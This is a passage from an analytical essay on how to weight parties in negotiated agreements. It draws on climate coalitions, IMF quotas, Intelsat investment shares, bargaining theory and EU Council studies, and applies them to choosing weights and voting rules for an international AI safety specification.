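| High-income Asia | 2.5 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| China | 2.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| India | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Middle East | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| Brazil | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Rest of the world | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

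The columns don't add up to zero, probably because each region discounts future transfers at its own rate. The United States, Japan and the European bloc pay under all five sets of weights, but the amounts vary widely. The United States pays almost five times as much under patience weights as under GDP weights. Brazil receives over nine times as much when regions get more weight for low exposure as when they get more weight for emission cuts.

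The model also illustrates the problem with measuring exposure in money. The United States, Japan and the European bloc together receive 65 per cent of the benefits of lower emissions, while India receives 5 per cent, although it has more people than those three combined. Reversing the researchers' formula to give more weight to regions with larger benefits would therefore mostly favour rich regions.

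But the 12 regions would not all sign. Yu and colleagues call an agreement stable if no signatory would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Without an agreement, the world cuts emissions by 6.9 per cent in the model's first year. If all 12 regions signed, it would cut them by 37.7 per cent. Under equal weights, the best stable agreement consists of China, India and Brazil and achieves a cut of 8.0 per cent, compared with 7.4 per cent under inverse-benefit weights. GDP weights do best, with 11.8 per cent, because they bring in the United States alongside China, Brazil and high-income Asia. But the United States gets $4.13 trillion as a signatory with two thirds of the weight, less than the $4.36 trillion it would get by staying outside the equal-weights agreement.

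A minimum guarantee increases participation more than any of these weights does. If each signatory receives at least what it would get by leaving, the best stable agreement achieves 36 per cent of the possible improvement in global welfare, compared with 23 per cent without the guarantee. With the guarantee, the weights no longer affect which agreements are stable.

These results apply only partly to an AI specification. In the model, weights affect emission cuts only by changing who signs, because the signatories always choose the cuts with the largest total payoff and then share the gains in money. Parties that cannot pay each other would have to divide the gains by adjusting how strict the specification is, so the weights would change its content.

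Weights can also differ from one part of an agreement to another. Under the Paris climate agreement, each country pledges its own contribution. In Harstad's (2022) model, each pledge maximises a weighted Nash product that gives other countries' payoffs less weight than the symmetric solution would. Each country therefore has the most influence over the part it must carry out. A specification could similarly give a country more weight on clauses that apply only within that country.

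### Quotas at the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial crises and has weighted votes by economic stake for decades. Each member has a quota, which determines how much it pays in and most of its voting power. The IMF's formula for calculating quotas is

(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95.

Each variable is a member's share of the world total, and the results are scaled to sum to 100 per cent. The GDP variable combines GDP at market exchange rates (60 per cent) with GDP adjusted for price differences (40 per cent). Openness measures a member's payments to and receipts from the rest of the world, and variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate.

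The formula combines measures of how much a country can contribute (GDP and reserves) with measures of how likely it is to need help (openness and variability). Governments disagree about this mixture, and some of the simulations in the IMF's *Quota Formula* drop variability.

The exponent of 0.95 slightly reduces the advantage of large economies. A country whose score inside the brackets is 100 times another's gets a quota about 79 times as large. Any exponent below 1 also means that a country would increase its total quota by splitting. With 0.95, two identical halves would together have 3.5 per cent more quota than the whole.

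Each IMF member gets one vote for every 100,000 units of its quota, measured in the IMF's unit of account, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. Under the quotas that governments agreed in 2010, the United States has 831,401 votes, or 16.5 per cent of the total. Andorra has 2,284, of which about 1,459 are basic votes. The basic votes almost triple Andorra's total but barely change the United States' total.

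The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* explains that some decisions need a majority of 70 or 85 per cent. The United States can block any decision that needs 85 per cent, including changes to the quotas.

The formula is only a guide, because governments negotiate the actual quotas. The IMF keeps updating the formula's data, which now run through 2023 (IMF, 2025), but the actual quotas change much more slowly. China, the world's second-largest economy, has 6.08 per cent of the votes, slightly less than Japan's 6.14 per cent. In September 2026, finance ministers and central bank governors from the BRICS group of emerging economies asked for a stronger voice, citing their countries' growing share of world output (Al-Monitor, *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions*, 2026). An agreed measure of stake is therefore not enough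 to keep weights up to date if the parties that would lose weight can block the change.

### Investment shares at Intelsat

Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, updated its weights automatically. The rules are in the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) and an accompanying operating agreement. Each member country appointed a signatory, usually a telecommunications company or agency, whose investment share was

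the signatory's use of the satellites / all signatories' use of the satellites.

Intelsat measured use by the charges each signatory owed per day over the previous six months, and recalculated the shares every March. No signatory's share could fall below 0.05 per cent, even if it did not use the satellites.

Votes on the Board of Governors, which ran the system, largely followed these shares, but no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. The other governors divided any excess equally. On a board of 21, for example, a governor with a 60 per cent share would have passed one percentage point to each of the other 20, tripling the vote of a governor with 0.5 per cent. The board had to seek unanimity first. If that failed, a proposal needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three governors, whatever their shares. Member countries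 also met in an assembly where each had one vote.

The American share fell substantially over time. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) puts it at 60.1 per cent in 1964, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent. The founders had estimated future use from international telephone traffic and domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls between the US mainland and Hawaii increased the American share. The 40 per cent cap took effect in 1973. By 1996, the American signatory had 19 per cent of the investment and of the board's votes, according to *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

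Intelsat's rule also discouraged signatories from exaggerating their stake. A signatory with a larger share had to provide more of the capital, though it also received more of the profits. It could ask for a smaller share if others were willing to take on more.

Use was a reasonable measure of stake for a telephone and television network, since the countries that relied on it most also paid for most of it. Use would be a poorer measure for an AI system that can harm people who never use it. If R banned the system but people elsewhere could still use it to attack R's power grid, R would have the minimum share despite having a great deal to lose.

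## Weights that come from bargaining power

An arbitrator could justify a weight by population, contribution or exposure, but weights can also arise without an arbitrator. When parties make offers under fixed rules and each pursues its own interests, they can end up at a weighted Nash solution. The weights then depend on who can better tolerate delay and who gets to make proposals. These weights predict what the parties will agree to, which may differ from what they ought to agree to. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, write that this kind of theory has "only peripheral relevance" to the question of what a just agreement is.

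### Patience

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, parties 1 and 2 divide one unit of money. Party 1 proposes a division. If party 2 refuses, it makes a counter-offer after a short delay, and they take turns until one of them accepts. There is no deadline, but both would rather have the money sooner. A party's discount rate r measures how strongly it prefers earlier payment. At a rate of 5 per cent a year, one unit received a year from now is worth e^(−0.05), or about 0.951, today.

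Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the fractions of a payoff's value that remain for each party after one delay. Suppose party 1 asks for a share of x whenever it proposes, and party 2 offers party 1 a share of y. Each proposer offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless, so

y = δ₁x and 1 − x = δ₂(1 − y).

Substituting the first equation into the second gives x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). Rubinstein proved that this is the only possible outcome if neither party believes threats that the other would not want to carry out. For a short delay of length t, 1 − δ₂ is about r₂t and 1 − δ₁δ₂ is about (r₁ + r₂)t. As the delay shrinks, party 1's share therefore approaches

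w₁ = r₂/(r₁ + r₂).

Suppose party 1 discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and party 2 at 10 per cent. The formula gives party 1 a weight of 0.10/0.15, or 2/3.

| Time between offers | Party 1's share if it proposes first | Party 1's share if party 2 proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.683 | 0.650 |
| One month | 0.668 | 0.665 |
| Approaching zero | 0.667 | 0.667 |

When offers follow each other quickly, the advantage of going first disappears, but the more patient side still gets a larger share. A government that needs a deal before an election, or a firm that is running out of cash, will accept less than one that can wait.

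Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected alternating offers to Nash's solution. The connection also holds on a curved frontier. Moving from party 1's proposal to party 2's multiplies party 1's gain by δ₁ and party 2's by 1/δ₂. The weighted product is therefore the same at both proposals if δ₁^w₁ = δ₂^w₂, or equivalently r₁w₁ = r₂w₂. The weights w₁ = r₂/(r₁ + r₂) and w₂ = r₁/(r₁ + r₂) satisfy this condition. Along the frontier of a convex set, the product rises to a single peak and then falls, so the peak must lie between the two proposals. As the delay shrinks, the proposals converge to the peak from both sides.

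*A noncooperative foundation of the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution* (Kawamori, 2014) extends the result to any number of parties, in a model where the first party to reject a proposal makes the next one. Each party's weight is proportional to 1/r, where r is its discount rate. Four parties with discount rates of 5, 10, 10 and 20 per cent would have weights of 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9.

The formula depends on delay reducing each party's payoff by a percentage. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein also describe the case where each party instead pays a fixed cost per round, such as a delegation's hotel bill. If party 1 proposes first and has the lower cost, it gets the whole unit. If it has the higher cost, it gets only an amount equal to party 2's cost per round. A tiny difference in costs can therefore determine who gets almost the whole unit, so an analyst needs to know which kind of cost the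 parties face before using discount rates as weights.

Anbarci and Sun credit the 1986 article with making weighted Nash solutions popular in models of job search and money. Many of these models give firms and workers unequal weights but assume that everyone discounts the future at the same rate. In the theory that is supposed to justify the weights, equal discount rates lead to equal weights.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky also analyse a second reason to settle, the risk that talks collapse after any refusal. If both parties face the same risk and neither minds delay itself, δ₁ and δ₂ are equal, and so are the weights. Unequal weights must then come from something else, such as an unequal chance to make proposals.

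### The right to propose

Britz, Herings and Predtetchinski (2010), in *Non-cooperative Support for the Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solution*, study talks among any number of parties who must all consent. In each round, one party proposes an agreement and the others accept or reject it. After a rejection, the talks continue with probability δ; otherwise they end and everyone gains 0.

Their theorem covers quite general rules for choosing the proposer. In the simplest case, party i proposes with probability pᵢ in every round. The following simplified argument shows why these probabilities become the weights as the risk of collapse approaches zero.

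1. Let vᵢ be what party i expects to gain at the start of a round. If it rejects a proposal, its expected gain is δvᵢ. A proposer therefore offers every other party j exactly δvⱼ and keeps whatever remains.
2. When party i proposes, it gets δvᵢ plus a bonus eᵢ. It proposes with probability pᵢ, so vᵢ = δvᵢ + pᵢeᵢ, and the bonus is eᵢ = (1 − δ)vᵢ/pᵢ.
3. As δ approaches 1, every bonus shrinks to zero. All the proposals therefore converge to one agreement, with gains a₁, …, aₙ.
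4. All the proposals lie on the frontier. If the frontier is smooth, it is almost flat near the common agreement, so some sum λ₁g₁ + … + λₙgₙ is almost the same for every proposal. The proposals differ only in who receives a bonus, so λᵢeᵢ must be the same for every party. By the second step, λᵢaᵢ must then be proportional to pᵢ.
5. By Brangewitz and Gamp's condition, an agreement that maximises such a sum is the weighted Nash solution with weights proportional to λᵢaᵢ. The weights are therefore p₁, …, pₙ.

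Suppose three parties divide one unit and propose with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If δ = 0.9, the first party keeps 0.55 when it proposes and gets 0.45 when another party does, which averages 0.5. If δ = 0.99, it gets 0.505 and 0.495 respectively. Its average share always equals its chance of proposing. As the risk of collapse falls, who proposes matters less.

Miyakawa had already proved the result for constant probabilities, as had Laruelle and Valenciano (2008). Their paper, *Noncooperative foundations of bargaining power in committees and the Shapley-Shubik index*, also relates the result to committees with a voting rule. Britz and colleagues allow the next proposer to depend on the current one, and show that each party's weight is then its long-run share of proposals. Suppose A makes the next proposal with probability 0.8 after its own proposal fails, and with probability 0.6 after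 B's fails. In the long run A makes three quarters of the proposals, so its weight is 3/4. If the parties take turns in a fixed order, their weights are equal.

A secretariat could therefore influence the weights through its rule for who writes the next draft. To weight the four representatives by population, it could pick one of their 1,805 million people at random before each round and let that person's representative write the draft. P would then write about 78 per cent of the drafts, though S could still refuse any of them.

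The theorem also assumes that parties never change their behaviour in response to the history of the talks. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein find this hard to justify. If a party ought to offer an equal split but has demanded 60 per cent in every round so far, the other party must still expect an equal split next time.

Another condition is that parties can always shift a little gain from one to another. This fails if they bargain only over a single number, such as the strictness level s. For that case, Herings and Predtetchinski (2010) found no general relationship between the limit of the proposals and the Nash solution. Suppose A gains s, B gains 1 − s, and C gains 1 − |s − 1/4|, so C likes s = 1/4 best. With equal weights, the Nash solution is about 0.37. But if each party proposes a third of the time, the agreement approaches 1/3. Near that level, C accepts any increase that B would accept,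 so C's veto has no effect and C influences the agreement only by proposing less strictness.

The two answers happen to coincide for the four representatives because the level approaches the combined probability that P or R proposes. Proposal probabilities might not work as weights on a clause where some representatives preferred a level in the middle.

### Weights and fallback positions

A party can also be powerful because it does well without an agreement, and this power belongs in the disagreement point. Suppose A and B divide one unit with equal weights, and without an agreement A would have 0.4 and B nothing. A then gets 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. A also gets 0.7 if neither would have anything without an agreement but A has a weight of 0.7. If the total doubles and the disagreement payoffs stay the same, A gets 1.2 in the first case and 1.4 in the second.

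| A's advantage | A's payoff when the total is 1 | A's payoff when the total is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement payoff of 0.4, weight of 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Disagreement payoff of 0, weight of 0.7 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Disagreement payoff of 0.4, weight of 0.7 | 0.82 | 1.52 |

In the last row, the analyst counts one advantage twice. A has a good fallback position, which the analyst correctly enters as a disagreement payoff of 0.4. If the analyst also raises A's weight to 0.7 because A "is powerful", the prediction rises from 0.70 to 0.82 although nothing about A has changed. The same mistake is easy to make with patience, since a party with a good income during the talks looks patient even if its discount rate is ordinary.

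A single agreement cannot reveal which kind of power A has. If A's weight is w, its disagreement payoff is d, B's is 0 and the total is T, A receives

(1 − w)d + wT.

Many pairs of w and d give the same payoff for one value of T, but an analyst who knows the payoffs at two totals can work out both w and d. In the first row, A's payoff rises by 0.5 when the total rises by 1, so w is 0.5, and a payoff of 0.7 then implies that d is 0.4. This works only if w and d do not change with the total. With AI they may, because a discovery that makes a shared system more valuable could also make it more valuable to build one alone.

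An option to leave the talks affects the bargain differently from a disagreement payoff. In the result that Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein report for two equally patient parties, an option worth 0.4 to A changes nothing when delays are short, because A would get 0.5 without it and so cannot credibly threaten to leave. If the option is worth 0.6, B has to offer A exactly 0.6, whereas a disagreement payoff of 0.6 would give A 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The 0.4 in the table must therefore be something that A receives while the talks are stalled, or after a collapse that neither party chose. A developer's income from its existing products during the talks would qualify, but an invitation to join a rival project would not if the developer can accept it only by leaving.

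When a party can leave also matters. In that model, a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so its opponent always has a last chance to keep it from leaving. Avner Shaked found that if a party can leave as soon as its opponent refuses an offer, there are several equilibria, and in some of them the party can credibly threaten that its current offer is final.

### Power and payoffs

Görlach and Motz (2024), in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games*, argue that a party's payoff can be a misleading measure of its power. In one of their examples, a hawkish country, a dovish country and a moderate country must agree on how to respond to an attack, and they choose the moderate country's favourite policy. The moderate country may have dominated the talks, or it may have had no influence while the other two compromised.

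In their second example, player 1 receives a whole cake with probability 0.9 and the game ends. Otherwise player 2 proposes to keep the whole cake, and player 1 accepts. Player 1's expected share is 90 per cent, but its preferences never affect the outcome. The division would be the same if player 1 wanted to give the whole cake away.

Görlach and Motz therefore measure a player's power by how much the outcome changes when that player's preferences change. They replace the player's preferences with those of each other player in turn, and compare the resulting change in outcome with the change that would occur if the player were a dictator. They prove that only this measure satisfies five axioms, one of which assigns zero power to a player whose preferences never affect the outcome, as in the cake example.

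For the strictness clause, weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for P, Q, R and S give a level of 0.6. If S switched to wanting more strictness, the level would rise to 0.7. The same switch by a dictator would move the level from 0 to 1, so S has a power of 0.1, equal to its weight, even though it gains 0.4.

The test requires knowing what the parties would have agreed to if one of them had wanted something else. Researchers can calculate this in a model, but for a real negotiation they must first estimate the model. The measure also does not identify the source of a party's influence, so it cannot replace the distinction between weights and disagreement payoffs.

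### Tests on the EU Council

Researchers can test power weights on the Council of the European Union because they know what many governments wanted before reaching a decision. In *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, Schneider, Finke and Bailer (2010) compared several bargaining models on 66 legislative decisions. The data came from interviews with more than 150 experts, mostly officials who had watched the negotiations. For each of 162 disputed issues, the experts placed every government, the Commission and the Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100 and rated how much each cared about the issue.

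The symmetric Nash model uses only the participants' positions. The power-weighted model adds exponents based on the Shapley–Shubik index, which is the Shapley value applied to voting. A third model gives more weight to governments with stronger domestic constraints, such as a powerful parliamentary committee that disagrees with its government. A fourth accounts for how much each participant cares about the issue. The median position is a benchmark.

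| Model | Average error, in points | Predictions off by less than 0.1% | Predictions off by less than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median position | 27.2 | 54 | 63 |
| Symmetric Nash | 21.0 | 33 | 70 |
| Domestic constraints | 22.9 | 29 | 63 |
| Power-weighted Nash | 25.5 | 58 | 74 |
| Salience | 19.5 | 31 | 73 |

Adding voting power makes predictions worse on average but also produces the largest number of almost perfect predictions. Both can be true because the power-weighted model tends to pick a side. On an issue with only two positions, 0 and 100, a model that picks a side is either exactly right or off by 100 points, while one that predicts 50 is always off by 50. Schneider and colleagues find that the power-weighted model does worse when positions are polarised, and that compromise models then have an advantage.

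Issues that required unanimity among the governments are the closest to a specification that everyone must sign. On 39 such issues where the Parliament was only consulted, the average error was 16.3 points for the symmetric model and 17.3 for the power-weighted one. On another 12, where the Parliament also had to agree, the errors were 22.0 and 27.6. The symmetric model, which uses equal weights, had the lower average error in both groups, though 12 issues are too few to support a strong conclusion.

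The salience model has the smallest average error, and Schneider and colleagues conclude that participants are weaker when they care more about an issue. They treat salience as a proxy for impatience, which fits Rubinstein's theory. If they are right, negotiators who care intensely tend to do worse in actual talks, but weighting by stake would help them. The salience model also uses the Shapley–Shubik index as the probability of proposing first, so its success does not show that voting power is irrelevant.

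The study also cannot easily separate weights from disagreement payoffs, because it sets each party's disagreement utility to what the party could expect if chance decided the outcome, with everyone equally likely to be lucky. A party with a good fallback position would therefore look like one with a large weight. Schneider and colleagues report that including the status quo makes little difference to accuracy, but the status quo is not always what a government could achieve on its own.

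Votes may also be a poor measure of power in the Council. Häge, in *Bargaining power in informal decision-making in the Council of the European Union*, points out that most negotiations take place in working parties and committees, where national officials and diplomats with no formal power to decide follow largely unwritten rules. The results are evidence against using voting power as a general predictor of who gets what, but they provide much less evidence about patience or control of the draft, which the study did not measure directly.

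### Should weights reflect power?

The practical argument for power weights is that an agreement that ignores power may not last. Suppose A and B divide one unit equally, but A could get 0.6 by leaving. A will refuse to sign, or will sign and leave later. A safety specification that the most capable developers abandon protects very few people, so the weaker parties may prefer an agreement that favors the stronger parties to no agreement.

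Stability justifies giving A 0.6, since A will stay for that, but not the 0.8 that A would get if 0.6 were its disagreement payoff. Vohra and Ray note that people have come to see it as a moral principle to give each party what it could get alone and then divide the rest. Their own theory of threats by coalitions instead suggests what they call a "pragmatic ethic", in which the parties should come as close as possible to equal total payoffs and depart from equality only where some group would otherwise walk away. Under this ethic, A would get 0.6.

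Patience and control of the draft are even weaker grounds for giving a party extra weight. They help a party during negotiations but do not usually give it a reason to leave after signing. The exception is an agreement that the parties must renegotiate often, because a patient party could use each round to demand more.

The moral objection to power weights is that they turn an advantage into an entitlement. A party may be impatient because its people urgently need the agreement, and giving it a smaller weight for its impatience would penalise them for that need. A weight written into a charter can also outlast the advantage that justified it, just as IMF voting shares lag behind changes in members' shares of the world economy.

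Power weights also affect what parties do before the talks. If an arbitrator gives A what it could get alone and divides the rest equally, every 0.1 that A adds to what it could get alone raises its final payoff by 0.05. A would therefore have a reason to build up its capacity to act alone even if it never intended to use it. If the arbitrator instead divides everything equally and only guarantees that A gets as much as it could by leaving, A has no such incentive while leaving is worth less than 0.5. Above 0.5, the incentive is stronger than under the first rule, because A receives the full value of each improvement.

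### States and firms that can build advanced AI alone

Suppose Q, one of the four representatives, can build an advanced AI system without the others. The representatives otherwise have equal weights, and the other three get 0 if the talks fail. The effect of Q's ability on the strictness level depends on how that ability enters the calculation.

| How Q's ability enters | Strictness level |
|---|---|
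| Not at all | 0.50 |
| As a disagreement utility of 0.4 | 0.36 |
| As an option to leave worth 0.4 | 0.50 |
| As an option to leave worth 0.6 | 0.40 |
| As an exponent 2.6 times everyone else's | 0.36 |
| As both the disagreement utility and the larger exponent | 0.24 |

A disagreement utility of 0.4 makes the specification much more lenient, and S benefits as much as Q even though S cannot build anything. Counting Q's ability twice would lower the level to less than half of what equal representatives would choose. If Q could build its own system only by leaving for good, an option worth 0.4 would justify no change.

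An analyst also has to ask what the others would do if Q left. Vohra and Ray give the example of four firms considering a cartel. If two of them threaten to leave, what those two could earn depends on whether the remaining firms stay together. Likewise, Q's departure might lead P to build a competing system with no shared safety rules, so Q might not be better off alone even though it can build alone. If Q expected a utility of −0.4 from that race, the agreed level would be about 0.57, stricter than if Q had no special ability.

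A firm's bargaining power depends partly on governments. A developer that can keep selling its system during the talks has a good fallback position and little reason to hurry. If its home government banned new releases until the parties agreed on a specification, both advantages would shrink, even though the firm would have the same engineers and computers. The ban would immediately lower the firm's disagreement payoff, but not a weight based on its technical capability.

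## Choosing weights for an AI specification

Population, stake and power can each justify different weights, and the choice heavily affects what the four representatives agree to. On the strictness clause, the agreed level s equals the combined weight of P and R. In the last row of the table, weights are assumed to follow shares of computing power, with 15 per cent for P, 75 per cent for Q and 5 per cent each for R and S.

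| Weights | Weighted Nash level | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | any level |
| Square root of population | 0.69 | 1 |
| Population | 0.81 | 1 |
| Computing power | 0.20 | 0 |

With population weights, the weighted median is 1, the majority's choice in a direct vote, which Q and S have no reason to sign.

The Nash levels depend on the assumptions that every constituency is unanimous, that nobody gains anything without an agreement, and that each further step in strictness matters as much as the one before. Errors in these assumptions can matter as much as the choice of weights. If P and R gained √s instead of s, population weights would give a level of 0.68 instead of 0.81, about the same as square-root weights give with linear gains. If Q had a utility of 0.4 without an agreement, population weights would give 0.49, slightly less than equal weights give without that fallback.

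The example also assumes that the representatives report their preferences truthfully. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) treats misreporting as the main issue when parties with different preferences try to influence one AI model.

### Collective consent

The ARIA-funded project Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems uses voting theory rather than bargaining theory. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy et al., 2026), a paper from this project, examines which options a society should consent to. Each voter rates the options and marks those they find acceptable. The result is a set of options that society could defend, one of which is chosen later.

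Under a rule called the disapproval veto core, every voter counts equally and larger groups can veto more options, so nobody has to set a weight for population. A group with a fraction f of the voters can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and prefers more than a fraction 1 − f of the options to it. If a fifth of the voters agree, they can therefore block roughly the fifth of the options they like least. Hervé Moulin showed in 1981 that giving groups more veto power than this risks leaving no option unblocked.

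Suppose all 1,805 million people in the four constituencies vote on the strictness level, and each finds only their favourite level acceptable. The 81 per cent who want more strictness can block every level below 0.81, and the 19 per cent who want less can block every level above it. This leaves only 0.81, which is also the population-weighted Nash level. The veto rule and the Nash rule agree here because gains are linear. The veto rule depends on rankings, not the sizes of gains, so it would still select 0.81 if P and R gained √s.

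People who accept more levels block fewer of them. Suppose the supporters of strictness accept any level from 0.6 upwards, and the others accept any level up to 0.7. The table compares four of the rules that Dong and colleagues analyse.

| Rule | Levels that receive consent |
|---|---|
| At least half of the voters accept the level | 0.60 to 1 |
| Disapproval veto core | 0.60 to 0.81 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 0.60 to 0.76 |
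| Approval-weighted veto core, then a comparison between options | 0.60 to 0.70 |

The approval-weighted version compares a group's size with the number of people who accept the option, instead of with the whole electorate. Q and S have 345 million people, and 1,460 million people accept a high level. The ratio is 0.24, so Q and S can block levels above 0.76. If there is an option that everyone accepts, the comparison in the last row excludes any option that someone rejects.

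Such a vote could come before the bargaining. If the representatives then had to choose a level between 0.60 and 0.70, equal weights would give 0.60, square-root weights 0.69 and population weights 0.70. The gap between the levels chosen under equal and population weights would shrink from 0.31 to 0.10.

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets. One contains 319 cases in which people ranked four AI responses to an ethical question and could mark responses as unacceptable. In 50 of these cases, simple majority approval let through at least one response that a minority should have been able to block. The disapproval veto core prevented this, but in 52 cases it let through a response that fewer than half of the participants accepted. The approval-weighted version avoided both problems. Dong and colleagues assume truthful voters and leave strategic voting for later work.

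Giving everyone in a dataset equal weight favours countries that are overrepresented in it. The 319 cases come from a study for which OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. About a third of them lived in the United States, which has roughly 4 per cent of the world's population. If a developer used these answers without correction, the sampling plan would set the weights, even if nobody intended it to. US residents would then have about eight times the weight that their share of the world's population would give them.

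### Population shares in AI training

Developers commonly train AI systems on people's preferences using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, the developer fits a score to their choices, and training pushes the system towards high-scoring responses. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, show that this can exaggerate a small majority. If slightly more than half of the evaluators prefer one response to another, the trained system gives only that response, at least when nothing else in the training counteracts this. A newer method that treats training as a game between two systems has the same problem.

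Kim and colleagues want the system to give each group's favourite response with a probability at least roughly proportional to the group's share of the population. If the probability is exactly proportional, this is the lottery that Anbarci and Sun use to interpret weights, in which a randomly drawn person is dictator. If a system had to choose between acting strictly and acting leniently, this lottery would make it act strictly 81 per cent of the time. A strictness level of s = 0.81 has the same effect, because s is the share of contested situations in which the system must stop.

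A developer who sees only pairwise comparisons may be unable to work out how large the groups are. Suppose people rank three responses, A, B and C. In one population, half rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In another, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Every pairwise comparison is a tie in both populations, but A is the favourite of half the people in the first and of nobody in the second. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate the range of group sizes that fits the comparisons and choose a policy suited to that range. Governments negotiating a specification can instead get group sizes from a census.

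Their method also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, and this limit rises with the group's true size. The limit is tighter under the exact lottery, where a group with 19 per cent of the population can never get its favourite more than 19 per cent of the time, whatever it reports.

According to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, if a developer combines several models that each represent one group, population weights reproduce the frequency of opinions only if the groups cover the population without overlapping and the weights match the groups' sizes. Equal weights are as sensitive to splitting groups here as they are to splitting constituencies. Wu and Bodhwani add that protecting minorities or helping the worst-off group may require other weights.

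Their survey also explains why a good overall match can be misleading. Suppose 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of an equally large group prefer option A. A model that reversed the two figures would still predict the correct overall share of 50 per cent. A specification could make a similar mistake by being strict about the situations that worry Q and lenient about those that worry P, while keeping the agreed average strictness.

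### Medians for numerical limits

Many parts of a specification are numbers, such as the highest acceptable probability of an accident. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) suggests median-based procedures for such thresholds, because they limit the influence of outliers and strategic voters. A party that already wants more than the median cannot raise the median by exaggerating, but it could raise the mean that DiBS produces.

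This advantage disappears when one party has more than half the weight, because the weighted median is then always that party's favourite. P would set every threshold alone under population weights, and Q would under computing-power weights. Medians therefore work best when many parties take part and none dominates.

Bachmann and colleagues do not recommend a set of weights. They note that anonymity, a basic requirement in voting theory, rules out weighting countries by population, but they doubt that anonymity suits AI, since a system may affect some people much more than others. Their definition of fairness over many decisions also leaves the weights open: a group with a given percentage of the stakeholders, "appropriately weighted", should be able to influence at least that percentage of decisions.

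*Bargaining Over Bias*, a 2026 conference paper, simulates 20 stakeholders negotiating a fairness threshold for an AI system, a weight for harm, and the amount of accuracy they would give up. Over 150 rounds, a method that narrows the terms using medians and then applies Nash bargaining reached a welfare score of 4.06, compared with 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone. The combined method produced an agreement in every round, while a unanimity rule never did.

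The welfare score, however, is the sum of the stakeholders' satisfaction, whereas Nash bargaining maximises a weighted product of gains. In the example of the four constituencies, if gains are in a common unit, the 1,805 million people gain a total of 1,460 million at the weighted median of s = 1, but only about 1,247 million at the population-weighted Nash level. The total is 17 per cent higher at the median even though 345 million people gain nothing there. The simulation therefore supports using medians if the aim is a large total, but not if every party must gain enough to sign. To assess whether every party gains enough, the researchers would also have to report the smallest gains and the product of gains.

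### What people consider a good compromise

Experiments can show whether people find the Nash product reasonable. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine asked American adults to choose the best compromise among three health proposals affecting three groups. In one scenario, the proposals reduce the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
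|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the largest sum and the third has the largest product. In scenarios where the two methods disagreed, participants who saw only the numbers chose the Nash option in 116 of 216 responses and the option with the largest sum in 37. Those who saw charts chose the Nash option in 145 to 165 of 216 responses. This preference held even when the chart showed the sums as areas, which should have made the largest sum easier to notice.

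The researchers' formula gives each group an exponent that reflects its size, but all three groups in these scenarios had the same number of people. The results therefore support multiplying gains rather than adding them, but provide no evidence about population weights. The researchers suggest varying group sizes in future work.

The scenario above would suit such a test. With weights proportional to size, the product is larger for the second proposal once group 1 shrinks to less than about 15 per cent of the people, because 101^0.85 is roughly 51. An experimenter could check whether participants switch to the second proposal at a similar point. If they still preferred $51 for everyone when group 1 had only 1 per cent of the people, that would suggest that they do not weight groups by population.

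### Unequal votes in a proposed AI institution

Some proposals for international AI bodies already include specific voting shares. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes an organisation modelled on Intelsat that would build AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Votes would follow ownership:

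- The United States would own 52 per cent.
- Eight other founders would share 15 per cent. They are the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.
- Countries that follow the rules on training AI would receive 10 per cent, half of it divided equally between countries and half by population.
- Other members could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would get no votes.

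The proposal gives the United States a majority as a concession to its power, because Forethought thinks it would not join otherwise. Forethought admits that a group of founders with so few of the world's people is unrepresentative and unjust. The proposal tries to compensate by limiting American control over the most important decisions. According to Forethought's summary of the series, other countries would have meaningful influence over a small number of decisions, while the United States would make the everyday ones.

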